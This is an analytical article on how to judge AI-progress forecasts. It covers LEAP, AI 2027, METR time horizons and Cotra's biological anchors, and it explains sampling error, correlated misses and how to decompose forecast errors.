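An interim table like this one is biased towards showing that people underestimated AI, because no forecast for December can prove too high until December is over. The table can't yet include Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high. It also lacks LEAP's 2026 questions about junior hiring, company valuations and data-centre capacity. The misses above are real, but the final tally will probably be less one-sided.

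### Which group came closest?

Todd ranks the groups by how well they forecast the past 18 months of AI progress. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it.

The 2022 tournament supports his ordering of experts and superforecasters, but LEAP supports it only in part. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that the two groups usually agree, and that when they disagree, experts tend to expect more progress. But the superforecasters' median for the 80% time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'.

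Comparisons with company leaders are much weaker, because nobody asked the leaders the same questions on the same day. LEAP's panelists gave medians for defined quantities, while company leaders made remarks in interviews and essays, often without a probability. Whoever compares them later also has to choose which remarks to include.

Todd suggests that when one of the leaders says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. He calls their error small, and in absolute terms it is, but an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted. At the same ratio, an event forecast to happen in three years would happen six years late.

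Forecasts about mathematics show how much the date of a forecast matters. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey, and their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, so both forecasts now look bad. But Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and could have seen AI systems reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad a month earlier, whereas the researchers answered before that result. He also names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. So many people make public predictions about AI that someone will usually have been right, so one success found afterwards is weak evidence of Schmidt's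 general accuracy.

Todd is also judging his own forecasts, and he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He reports his mistakes openly. Three outcomes fell within the ranges he gave LEAP, and two were well above them. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and so far it hasn't.

Despite these problems, the studies agree that since 2022, forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high, and forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been far too low. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers took as an extreme scenario, projected $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic had about $65 billion that month. But respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern, and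 several company leaders predicted dates that were too early.

People also disagree about whether these are the right quantities to forecast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He relies mainly on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied.

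This doesn't change the scores above, because LEAP asked about METR's measurements, which came in high. But it does mean that a forecaster can be too cautious about a benchmark and too optimistic about the work it is supposed to represent. Open Philanthropy found a similar split in 2023, when benchmarks were ahead of the forecasts and most other indicators were behind them. Naam's evidence covers only a few months, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

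## Telling sampling error from flawed assumptions

The low forecasts of benchmark scores since 2022 may come from a wrong assumption, shared by forecasters, about how fast AI improves. But a few related outcomes may also have been high by chance, or the tests may exaggerate progress. An evaluator can start by estimating how often chance alone would produce misses that large.

### Comparing the miss with the uncertainty around it

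The standardised miss divides the error by the uncertainty in both the forecast and the measurement:

*z* = (outcome − forecast) / √(forecast variance + measurement variance)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution and the stated uncertainties are right, *z* is above 1 or below −1 about 32% of the time, and above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as time horizons, the evaluator should measure everything in doublings.

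METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.69 doublings.

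Suppose a forecaster had expected 8 hours, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. An outcome of 16 hours is one doubling higher, so

*z* = 1 / √(0.5² + 0.69²) = 1.2

and luck would produce a miss that large about 24% of the time. An evaluator who treated METR's figure as exact would get a *z* of 2 and would wrongly call the forecast a clear failure. The normal curve is only an approximation, because METR's interval extends 0.9 doublings below 16 hours and 1.8 above it. If the evaluator calculates the standard deviation from the lower half alone, *z* rises to 1.5, which luck would produce about 14% of the time.

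One reading this uncertain can't distinguish between forecasts that differ by a few months. At a four-month doubling time, two forecasts three months apart differ by 0.75 doublings. Even if one of them is exactly right, a single reading will typically be only about 1.8 times as likely under that forecast as under the other.

The measurement variance belongs in the formula only if the forecast was about AI's underlying ability. The LEAP panel forecast the horizon that METR would *report*, so panelists' ranges should already have allowed for METR's measurement errors. Adding the measurement variance would count those errors twice.

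### How METR calculates its intervals

METR estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of redrawing. The program first draws families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that some families appear twice and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. After each redraw, it fits the success curve again and records the horizon. The middle 95% of the horizons from 10,000 redraws form the interval.

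The interval therefore shows how much the estimate might change with another set of tasks of the same kind. It is often very wide. A January post on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author, who helped write the original paper, has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous record.

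But redrawing the tasks can't reveal errors in how METR times them or in the curve it fits. METR (2026) estimated the size of several such errors in March:

| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on their 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way | – |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
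| Errors in the human task times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |

The assumed shape of the curve can make a model's estimated time horizon fall when its results improve. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the unaltered results, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. The curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

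The interval can also be too wide for an evaluator's purpose. METR's next published figure will be based on mostly the same tasks as before, so much of the uncertainty about task choice doesn't apply to a forecast of that figure. When METR (2026) reran five models on its old tasks with new testing software, the largest change was about 0.6 doublings, while the interval for Opus 4.5 on those tasks was about 3.6 doublings wide.

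### Why an error shared by all models doesn't average out

It might seem that averaging several models' horizons would remove most of the error. But tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to choose easy ones, every model's horizon is too high. The variance of an average of *n* models' errors is

shared variance + (individual variance / *n*)

If the shared and individual errors each have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the total error in one model's horizon is 0.71 doublings. Averaging four models reduces it to 0.56, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.5.

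Comparing models removes the shared error if it affects them all equally. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. An evaluator can therefore judge a forecast of the growth rate more precisely than a forecast of one model's horizon.

The shared error doesn't cancel if it affects long tasks more than short ones. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, they inflate the newest models' horizons but barely change those of older models, so progress appears to accelerate.

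### Counting outcomes honestly

Fifteen misses in one direction sound like strong evidence. But if one wave of investment moved all fifteen indicators, they are closer to one miss. The effective number of outcomes corrects for this:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors on *n* outcomes each have variance *σ*² and their average correlation is *ρ*, the average error has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent errors, each also with variance *σ*², has the same variance.

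Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 such predictions missed in the same direction by an average of 0.8 standard deviations.

| Correlation | Effective number of outcomes | *z* for the average miss | Chance of a miss this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 38% |

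Fifteen predictions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more predictions with the same correlation can never raise the effective number above two.

An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from one year's results, because a shared error moves every prediction together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. The evaluator also needs results from several earlier years. Without them, it is best to report the answer for a range of correlations, as in the table.

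Repeated runs of one AI system on the same task are also far from independent. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 0.67. METR's six runs per task then give about as much information as 1.4 independent attempts, so new tasks would add much more information than extra runs.

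METR's main statistical model treats runs as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this assumption "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but add that the fitted curves may still be right. METR partly corrects for similar tasks by reducing the weight of large families, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### Testing whether ranges are too narrow

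Another check is to count how many outcomes fell inside a forecaster's ranges. If a forecaster gives five well-calibrated 80% ranges and the outcomes are independent, all five ranges will contain the outcome 33% of the time, exactly four will 41% of the time, and three or fewer will 26% of the time. Three out of five is therefore only weak evidence of overconfidence.

Two of the five ranges that Todd gave LEAP have missed. If he meant them as 90% ranges, a result this poor would occur by chance only 8% of the time. Both of those ranges were too low, but two independent misses would fall on the same side half the time anyway. Two of his three successes appear to concern the end of 2026, so they could still become misses.

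A convincing test needs many more outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time. With 20 independent outcomes, an evaluator could call the ranges too narrow if 12 or fewer contained the outcome, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only 3% of the time. But this test would detect the forecaster's overconfidence only 58% of the time.

Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem. The AI Digest's survey collected up to about 2,900 ranges, but they covered only seven outcomes. A single surprise on revenue made 42% of respondents' ranges wrong at once, so the survey is a much weaker test of calibration than 2,900 independent ranges would be.

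### Four AI surprises in the 2022 tournament

Counting hits also ignores how far outside a range the outcome fell. The probabilities from the 2022 tournament, in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, carry more information. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities put the chance of all four at

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = about 1 in 32,000

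The domain experts' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500.

To interpret these figures, the evaluator needs to know what the probabilities refer to. The institute describes them as the probabilities each group assigned to the "achieved outcomes". If that meant a narrow band around the actual score, even excellent forecasters would have given it a low probability. Someone who spread her forecast evenly over ten bands would give the right one 10% every time. The phrase probably means a result at least as good as the actual one, since the institute uses the figures to show that forecasters underestimated AI. The rest of this calculation assumes that second reading.

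Independence is a poor assumption because better language models raise scores on all such tests together. No matter how the outcomes are related, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3%. The true joint probability is therefore between almost zero and 2.3%.

Multiplying the probabilities also makes the results look more surprising than they are, because the product would have been 1 in 16 even if all four outcomes had landed exactly on the forecasters' medians. A fairer test converts each probability into the number of standard deviations by which the outcome exceeded the forecast. For example, a result with a 20.1% chance of being matched or beaten is 0.84 standard deviations above the forecast. The superforecasters' forecasts were too low by an average of 1.40 standard deviations across the four outcomes. The table shows how often luck would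 produce forecasts that were too low by at least this much on average.

| Group and questions | Independent outcomes | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all four | 0.25% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Superforecasters, without the Olympiad | 1.8% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Experts, all four | 6.7% | 17% | 23% |
| Experts, without the Olympiad | 17% | 25% | 29% |

Some rows exclude the Mathematical Olympiad question because it may be on the list only as a result of AI doing well. It asked for the *year* in which AI would win gold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers questions that resolved by mid-2025, and this one could have resolved by then only if AI had already won gold. If AI had failed again in 2025, the question would have stayed open and been left out of the average. The other three questions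 asked for a score at a fixed date, so they would have been included however well AI did.

Even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, picking out the biggest surprises from all 38 resolved questions would turn up several. If the questions were independent, about four of the 38 outcomes should fall in the top 10% of the forecasts, and three of the superforecasters' four AI results did. The institute seems to have grouped the questions by subject, which is fairer than picking out surprises. But the 38 also include AI indicators other than these benchmarks, and a full test should include them.

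Luck could therefore easily explain the experts' results. It explains the superforecasters' results less easily, but four related outcomes, one of them dubious, aren't enough to show that they held a wrong assumption.

### Sampling error in expert panels

A panel's median also depends on who happened to take part. If an evaluator sorts the answers of 100 people chosen at random from a wider group, the group's median will lie between the 40th and 61st answers about 96% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

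If people's answers to a question about time horizons have a standard deviation of one doubling, the median of 100 answers has a sampling error of about 0.13 doublings. LEAP's medians for METR's 80% horizon, 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, differ by only 0.04 doublings, which is too small to show that superforecasters expect faster progress.

Sampling error this small can't explain a large miss. If the outcome is 1.5 doublings above the panel's median, surveying another thousand similar people would give almost the same median. The experts have read the same papers and seen the same trend lines, so their errors are highly correlated. Recruitment also biases the panel if people who expect rapid progress are more willing to answer surveys about AI.

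### Deciding whether one forecaster beat another

If two people forecast the same questions, much of the luck affects both equally. The evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each question and bootstrap those differences. Each redraw should include or omit related questions as a block, such as seven questions about computing power, just as METR redraws whole families of tasks. If the average difference keeps the same sign in at least 95% of the redraws, luck is an unlikely explanation. This test is unreliable with only four or five blocks.

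*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) applied a similar test to ForecastBench, a running competition between AI systems and human forecasters. Its market questions come from sites such as Polymarket, and the forecasters can see the market's price. For each of 527 entries, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entry's and resampled the questions 2,000 times. Only two entries clearly beat the market: an AI system called Cassi, by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median, by 0.0173.

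Dominus redrew questions one at a time, which makes the intervals too narrow if some questions are related. The superforecasters' lead over the market has a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, based on 57 questions. If those questions came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between score differences in the same group, the interval would be about 26% wider and would include zero.

Running hundreds of tests also produces false positives. Dominus counts 90 entries that might be no better or worse than the market, and about two of them would look better by chance. After correcting for all 527 tests, 442 entries did demonstrably worse than the market and none did demonstrably better.

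Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test because others had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose forecasts date from July 2024, but much less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute named because it ranked highly on the same leaderboard. In the institute's direct comparison, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters could easily have been luck (*p* = 0.41).

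### Signs of a flawed assumption

Once luck looks unlikely, the direction of the misses can suggest a cause, because a flawed assumption usually pushes them the same way. Eight independent misses would all fall on the same side by chance less than 1% of the time, but if the outcomes are correlated, this could easily happen by chance.

If the assumption is about a growth rate, the misses also get larger the further ahead people forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months, but they double every four. The next table compares her error, in doublings, with the error from random process noise that builds up to a standard deviation of half a doubling after one year, and with the error from a starting value that was half a doubling too low.

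| Length of forecast | Wrong growth rate | Process noise, typical size | Wrong starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 24 months | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

At three months, process noise and a wrong growth rate cause errors of about the same size, but by two years the error from the wrong growth rate is clearly larger. The error from this kind of process noise also grows, but only with the square root of time, so it doubles when the forecast is four times as long.

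Process noise can look like a flawed assumption for a while. If two major models are released early, every benchmark forecast for that quarter may be too low. A second round of forecasts helps distinguish noise from a flawed assumption. If forecasters start again from the current scores, their new forecasts should be as likely to be too high as too low, unless the underlying assumption is still wrong.

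Todd is a rare example of a forecaster who named the assumption behind his forecasts and changed it. By the end of 2025 he had stopped placing his forecasts between the slower and faster trends, and he says they then became more accurate. This would be expected if the assumption caused the misses. But only a handful of outcomes support this, and his later forecasts have had less time to be proved wrong.

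Measurement bias is harder to spot, because it can cause misses in the same direction round after round. The best check is to measure progress in another way and see whether the miss remains. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 143 days on their own tasks, using models from 2024, but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that the human times for the easiest SWE-bench problems were too short, which would make older models look weaker than they were and growth look faster. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 143 days would appear 2.7 doublings too cautious after one year on SWE-bench.

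METR's scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their version predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard curve did. They found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast made just before AI entered the 2-to-30-minute range would look too cautious even if the forecaster had correctly judged how much AI would improve.

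The easy stretch can't explain why LEAP's time-horizon forecasts for 2026 look too low, because the 80% horizon was already 1.5 hours when the panel answered, well beyond 30 minutes. The long tasks that METR never timed with humans could still be part of the explanation. But errors in their task times are unlikely to account for all of the faster growth since 2024, because that growth also appears in an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks without using human task times.

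## Finding which assumption failed

If chance and measurement error are unlikely to explain a miss, the evaluator can look for the assumption that caused it by writing the forecast as a chain of inputs, such as a starting value and a growth rate, and replacing each in turn with its actual value. The main cause is the input whose replacement removes most of the miss.

The order in which assumptions are replaced with actual values can change how much of the miss each one appears to explain. Suppose a café owner expects 100 customers a day to spend $10 each, for a total of $1,000, but 200 customers spend $20 each, for a total of $4,000. Correcting the number of customers first adds $1,000, and then correcting their spending adds $2,000. In the other order, spending adds $1,000 and customers add $2,000. Each error can therefore appear to account for one-third or two-thirds of the miss, even though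 both estimates were too low by a factor of two.

Logarithms remove this ambiguity for any forecast that multiplies its inputs, because they turn the product into a sum:

log(actual takings / forecast takings) = log(actual customers / forecast customers) + log(actual spending / forecast spending)

Each error now accounts for half of the miss, whichever one the evaluator corrects first. If the inputs combine in a more complicated way, the evaluator can correct them in several different orders and report the range of results.

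### The revenue miss in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest's 2025 survey used an outdated starting value for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because its figure for OpenAI was from August 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that the combined value was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The table shows how much of the respondents' error came from the outdated starting value and how much came from their growth rate.

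| Input | Forecast | Actual | Actual / forecast | Share of the miss (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.36 | 48% |
| Growth during 2025 | 3.40 times | 4.75 times | 1.40 | 52% |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 | 100% |

The outdated starting value accounts for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss if the evaluator corrects it first, and $8.1 billion if they correct it second.

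Epoch AI's analysis attributes the miss mainly to how fast revenue grew. Many respondents who explained their answers extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion. The analysis considers it unlikely that many people confused annualized revenue with the total for the year. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were vague.

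His reading and the table differ because we can't tell from a forecast of $16 billion which starting value and growth rate respondents used. The table assumes that they applied one year's growth to $4.7 billion. If they realised that this figure dated from August and allowed for 16 months of growth, their forecast implies growth of about 2.5 times a year, in the middle of the range they described. At that rate, $4.7 billion in August would have become $6.4 billion by December. The old starting value would then have caused no error, and growth would explain the whole miss. Growth therefore accounts for at least half of the miss and possibly all of it. A survey could settle which input was wrong by asking respondents for their growth rate as well as their final figure.

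### A wrong level or a wrong rate

A forecaster can also be right about how fast something grows but wrong about where it started. This is the main reason for *AI 2027*'s pace of 0.17 on AI's speedup of AI research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explains that the slope is similar to what the group expected, but the whole line is lower, because the group has since reduced its estimate for early 2025. (Lifland describes the grade there as progress being "17% slower" than predicted, apparently a slip, since the grade means 17% *as fast*.)

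In an invented example, a scenario predicts that the speedup will rise from 1.25 to 1.55 over some period. The forecaster later concludes that it actually rose from 1.03 to 1.30. The pace is 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, when measured from the original starting value, and 0.27/0.30, or 0.90, when measured from the revised one. The first figure is a fair grade for what the forecaster published, but someone who used it to predict future growth would be far too pessimistic.

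A wrong level causes a fixed delay, while a wrong rate causes a delay that grows with the distance to the milestone. Lifland and colleagues have a simple model that makes this easy to see. They assume that the speedup of coding, minus one, doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level that corresponds to Automated Coder:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required speedup − 1) / (present speedup − 1))

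Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20.

| Present speedup | Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 26 months | October 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 7.5 months | 32 months | April 2029 |

Lowering the present speedup from 2 to 1.5 halves the amount above 1, which delays any milestone by one doubling, or five months, no matter how distant it is. Lengthening the doubling time by 50% makes the whole wait 50% longer.

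The 1.04 comes from a controlled trial by METR, which provides some of the best evidence on the level. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026). *AI 2027* came out during that trial, so the result supports the group's decision to lower its starting estimate, but only indirectly, because these programmers weren't researchers at AI companies.

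METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (a speedup of about 1.22x), and the newcomers took 4% less (about 1.04x). Both confidence intervals include zero change.

The second trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI by a larger factor than the first, so comparing the two would not give a reliable rate of improvement. By the second trial, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR therefore considers its data very weak evidence of how much the speedup has increased. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for current tools.

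Employees answering Anthropic's staff surveys probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but their answers can still show how fast that help is growing if they exaggerate by a constant factor. The reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo estimates five months, also taking into account researchers who think growth is slower.

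The distinction applies to revisions too. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought Automated Coder required from three years to one. If the horizon doubles steadily from 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, the faster rate brings the milestone forward by 16 to 18 months and the lower requirement by six to nine, depending on which change is applied first. His full model is more complicated, and his median moved by about a year and a half in total, but the faster doubling probably mattered more.

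### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. She estimated how much computation developers would need to train such a system, using guesses from biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow and calculated when it would be enough. Her result centred on the 2050s.

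The growth estimate was a product:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same result with less computation. "Effective compute" counts such improvements as additional computation.

Nobody can score the date yet, but people have checked the inputs. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) does this for a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development. Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applies many of the same criticisms to Cotra's original.

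Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and on computation per dollar, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She left out changes in the length of training runs, which Alexander considers a reasonable simplification at the time. Her large error was on algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be 30% a year. The later estimate is 200%, or threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that better techniques and data cut development costs by a factor of three each year.

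Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year in total, and that it grew 10.7 times. On his figures, the error on algorithmic progress is the largest single error and explains about three-quarters of that gap on a log scale. Crox gives different totals for Davidson's model, 2.5 expected and about 12 actual, which would reduce the share to about half.

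On a log scale, about 70% of Cotra's error comes from her main source and about 30% from her own adjustment to it. The source was a paper that measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which is progress of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not for a system nobody has built.

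Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where few improvements remain, and hard ones. According to Alexander, AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on the algorithmic progress input. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used a single value for it instead of a range, which made the spread of results too narrow. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median.

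A scorer cannot substitute an actual value for the computation required for human-level AI, because nobody has built such a system. Cotra's guesses ranged widely, up to about 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Alexander argues that her highest and lowest guesses cancel out, so keeping only the guess he finds most plausible barely changes the forecast date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the computation required was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

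Crox's results give the objection more support than Alexander's account suggests. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox both updated the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's data and lowered the computation required for full automation of the economy by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

| Inputs replaced in Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
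|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Computation required | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is an average across his scenarios, some of which assume slower progress. Replacing the growth data brings the date forward by about five years if the evaluator does it first, and by about three if it is done second. Replacing the computation required changes the date by about eight years if done first and about six if done second, so it matters more than growth in either order.

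This second replacement is a judgement, not an observation. Crox assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The table shows which inputs the date is sensitive to, but it doesn't show that the new date is right. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches the current mood, but that isn't evidence either, because current forecasters may share the same mistakes.

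### Many curves through the same points

A breakdown like this assumes that the forecaster combined the inputs correctly. In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, challenged that assumption for the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. The simpler version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In the variant that titotal criticised most, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

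4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The next table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. It omits the further acceleration from AI helping with research, which the full model adds to both curves.

| Time since start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
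| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 months | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the curves are less than a third of a doubling apart, which is well within METR's uncertainty about a single model, so someone who had predicted either curve could claim a good fit. Yet two years later, AI can handle tasks of about eight working days on the first curve and about five working years on the second.

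titotal demonstrated the problem on METR's data. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and their dates for superhuman coders ran from less than a year away to never. He endorsed none of them. With only 11 data points, he argued, a model with six or more parameters can produce almost any future.

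He also noticed that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on its starting value. A model that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since the doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable. That answers the nanosecond example, but it also means an evaluator can't treat the starting horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs in this model.

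The group agrees that many different curves fit the past data, and it bases its case for acceleration on theory. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must speed up at some point. The group also argues that very long tasks depend on similar skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from one year to two should be easier than going from one minute to two.

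The first argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial once tasks take people weeks or months. If he is right, measurements of tasks that take minutes or hours can hardly test the part of the model that matters most. titotal wants strong theory or a good record of predictions before anyone bases decisions on such a model. The group answers that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

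### Wrong inputs that cancel

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and this exposed a programming error. The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when AI surpasses human coders. Lifland had meant to interpolate the part of this factor above one, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway through, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Before 2025 it fell below one, as if early AI tools had slowed research down.

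Fixing this error alone pushed the model's median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The group made other corrections too, some in response to criticism from titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few on its own initiative. Together, all the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Replacing the inputs one at a time would not have found the error, because it could have been there even if every input was right.

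The programming error had also made one version of the model look better than it was. That version assumed a steady doubling every 4.5 months, which the group had chosen to reflect recent progress and which was much faster than the long-run average of about seven months. Running it backwards should have made the oldest AI systems look far too weak. But the error slowed past progress in the model, which roughly offset the short doubling time, so the curve passed fairly close to the early data. Once the group fixed the code, the fit to the three earliest points became substantially worse, although the fit from 2024 onwards improved. The accelerating version fitted the past better after the fix, but AI Futures Project attributes much of this to luck, since nobody had tested it before publication.

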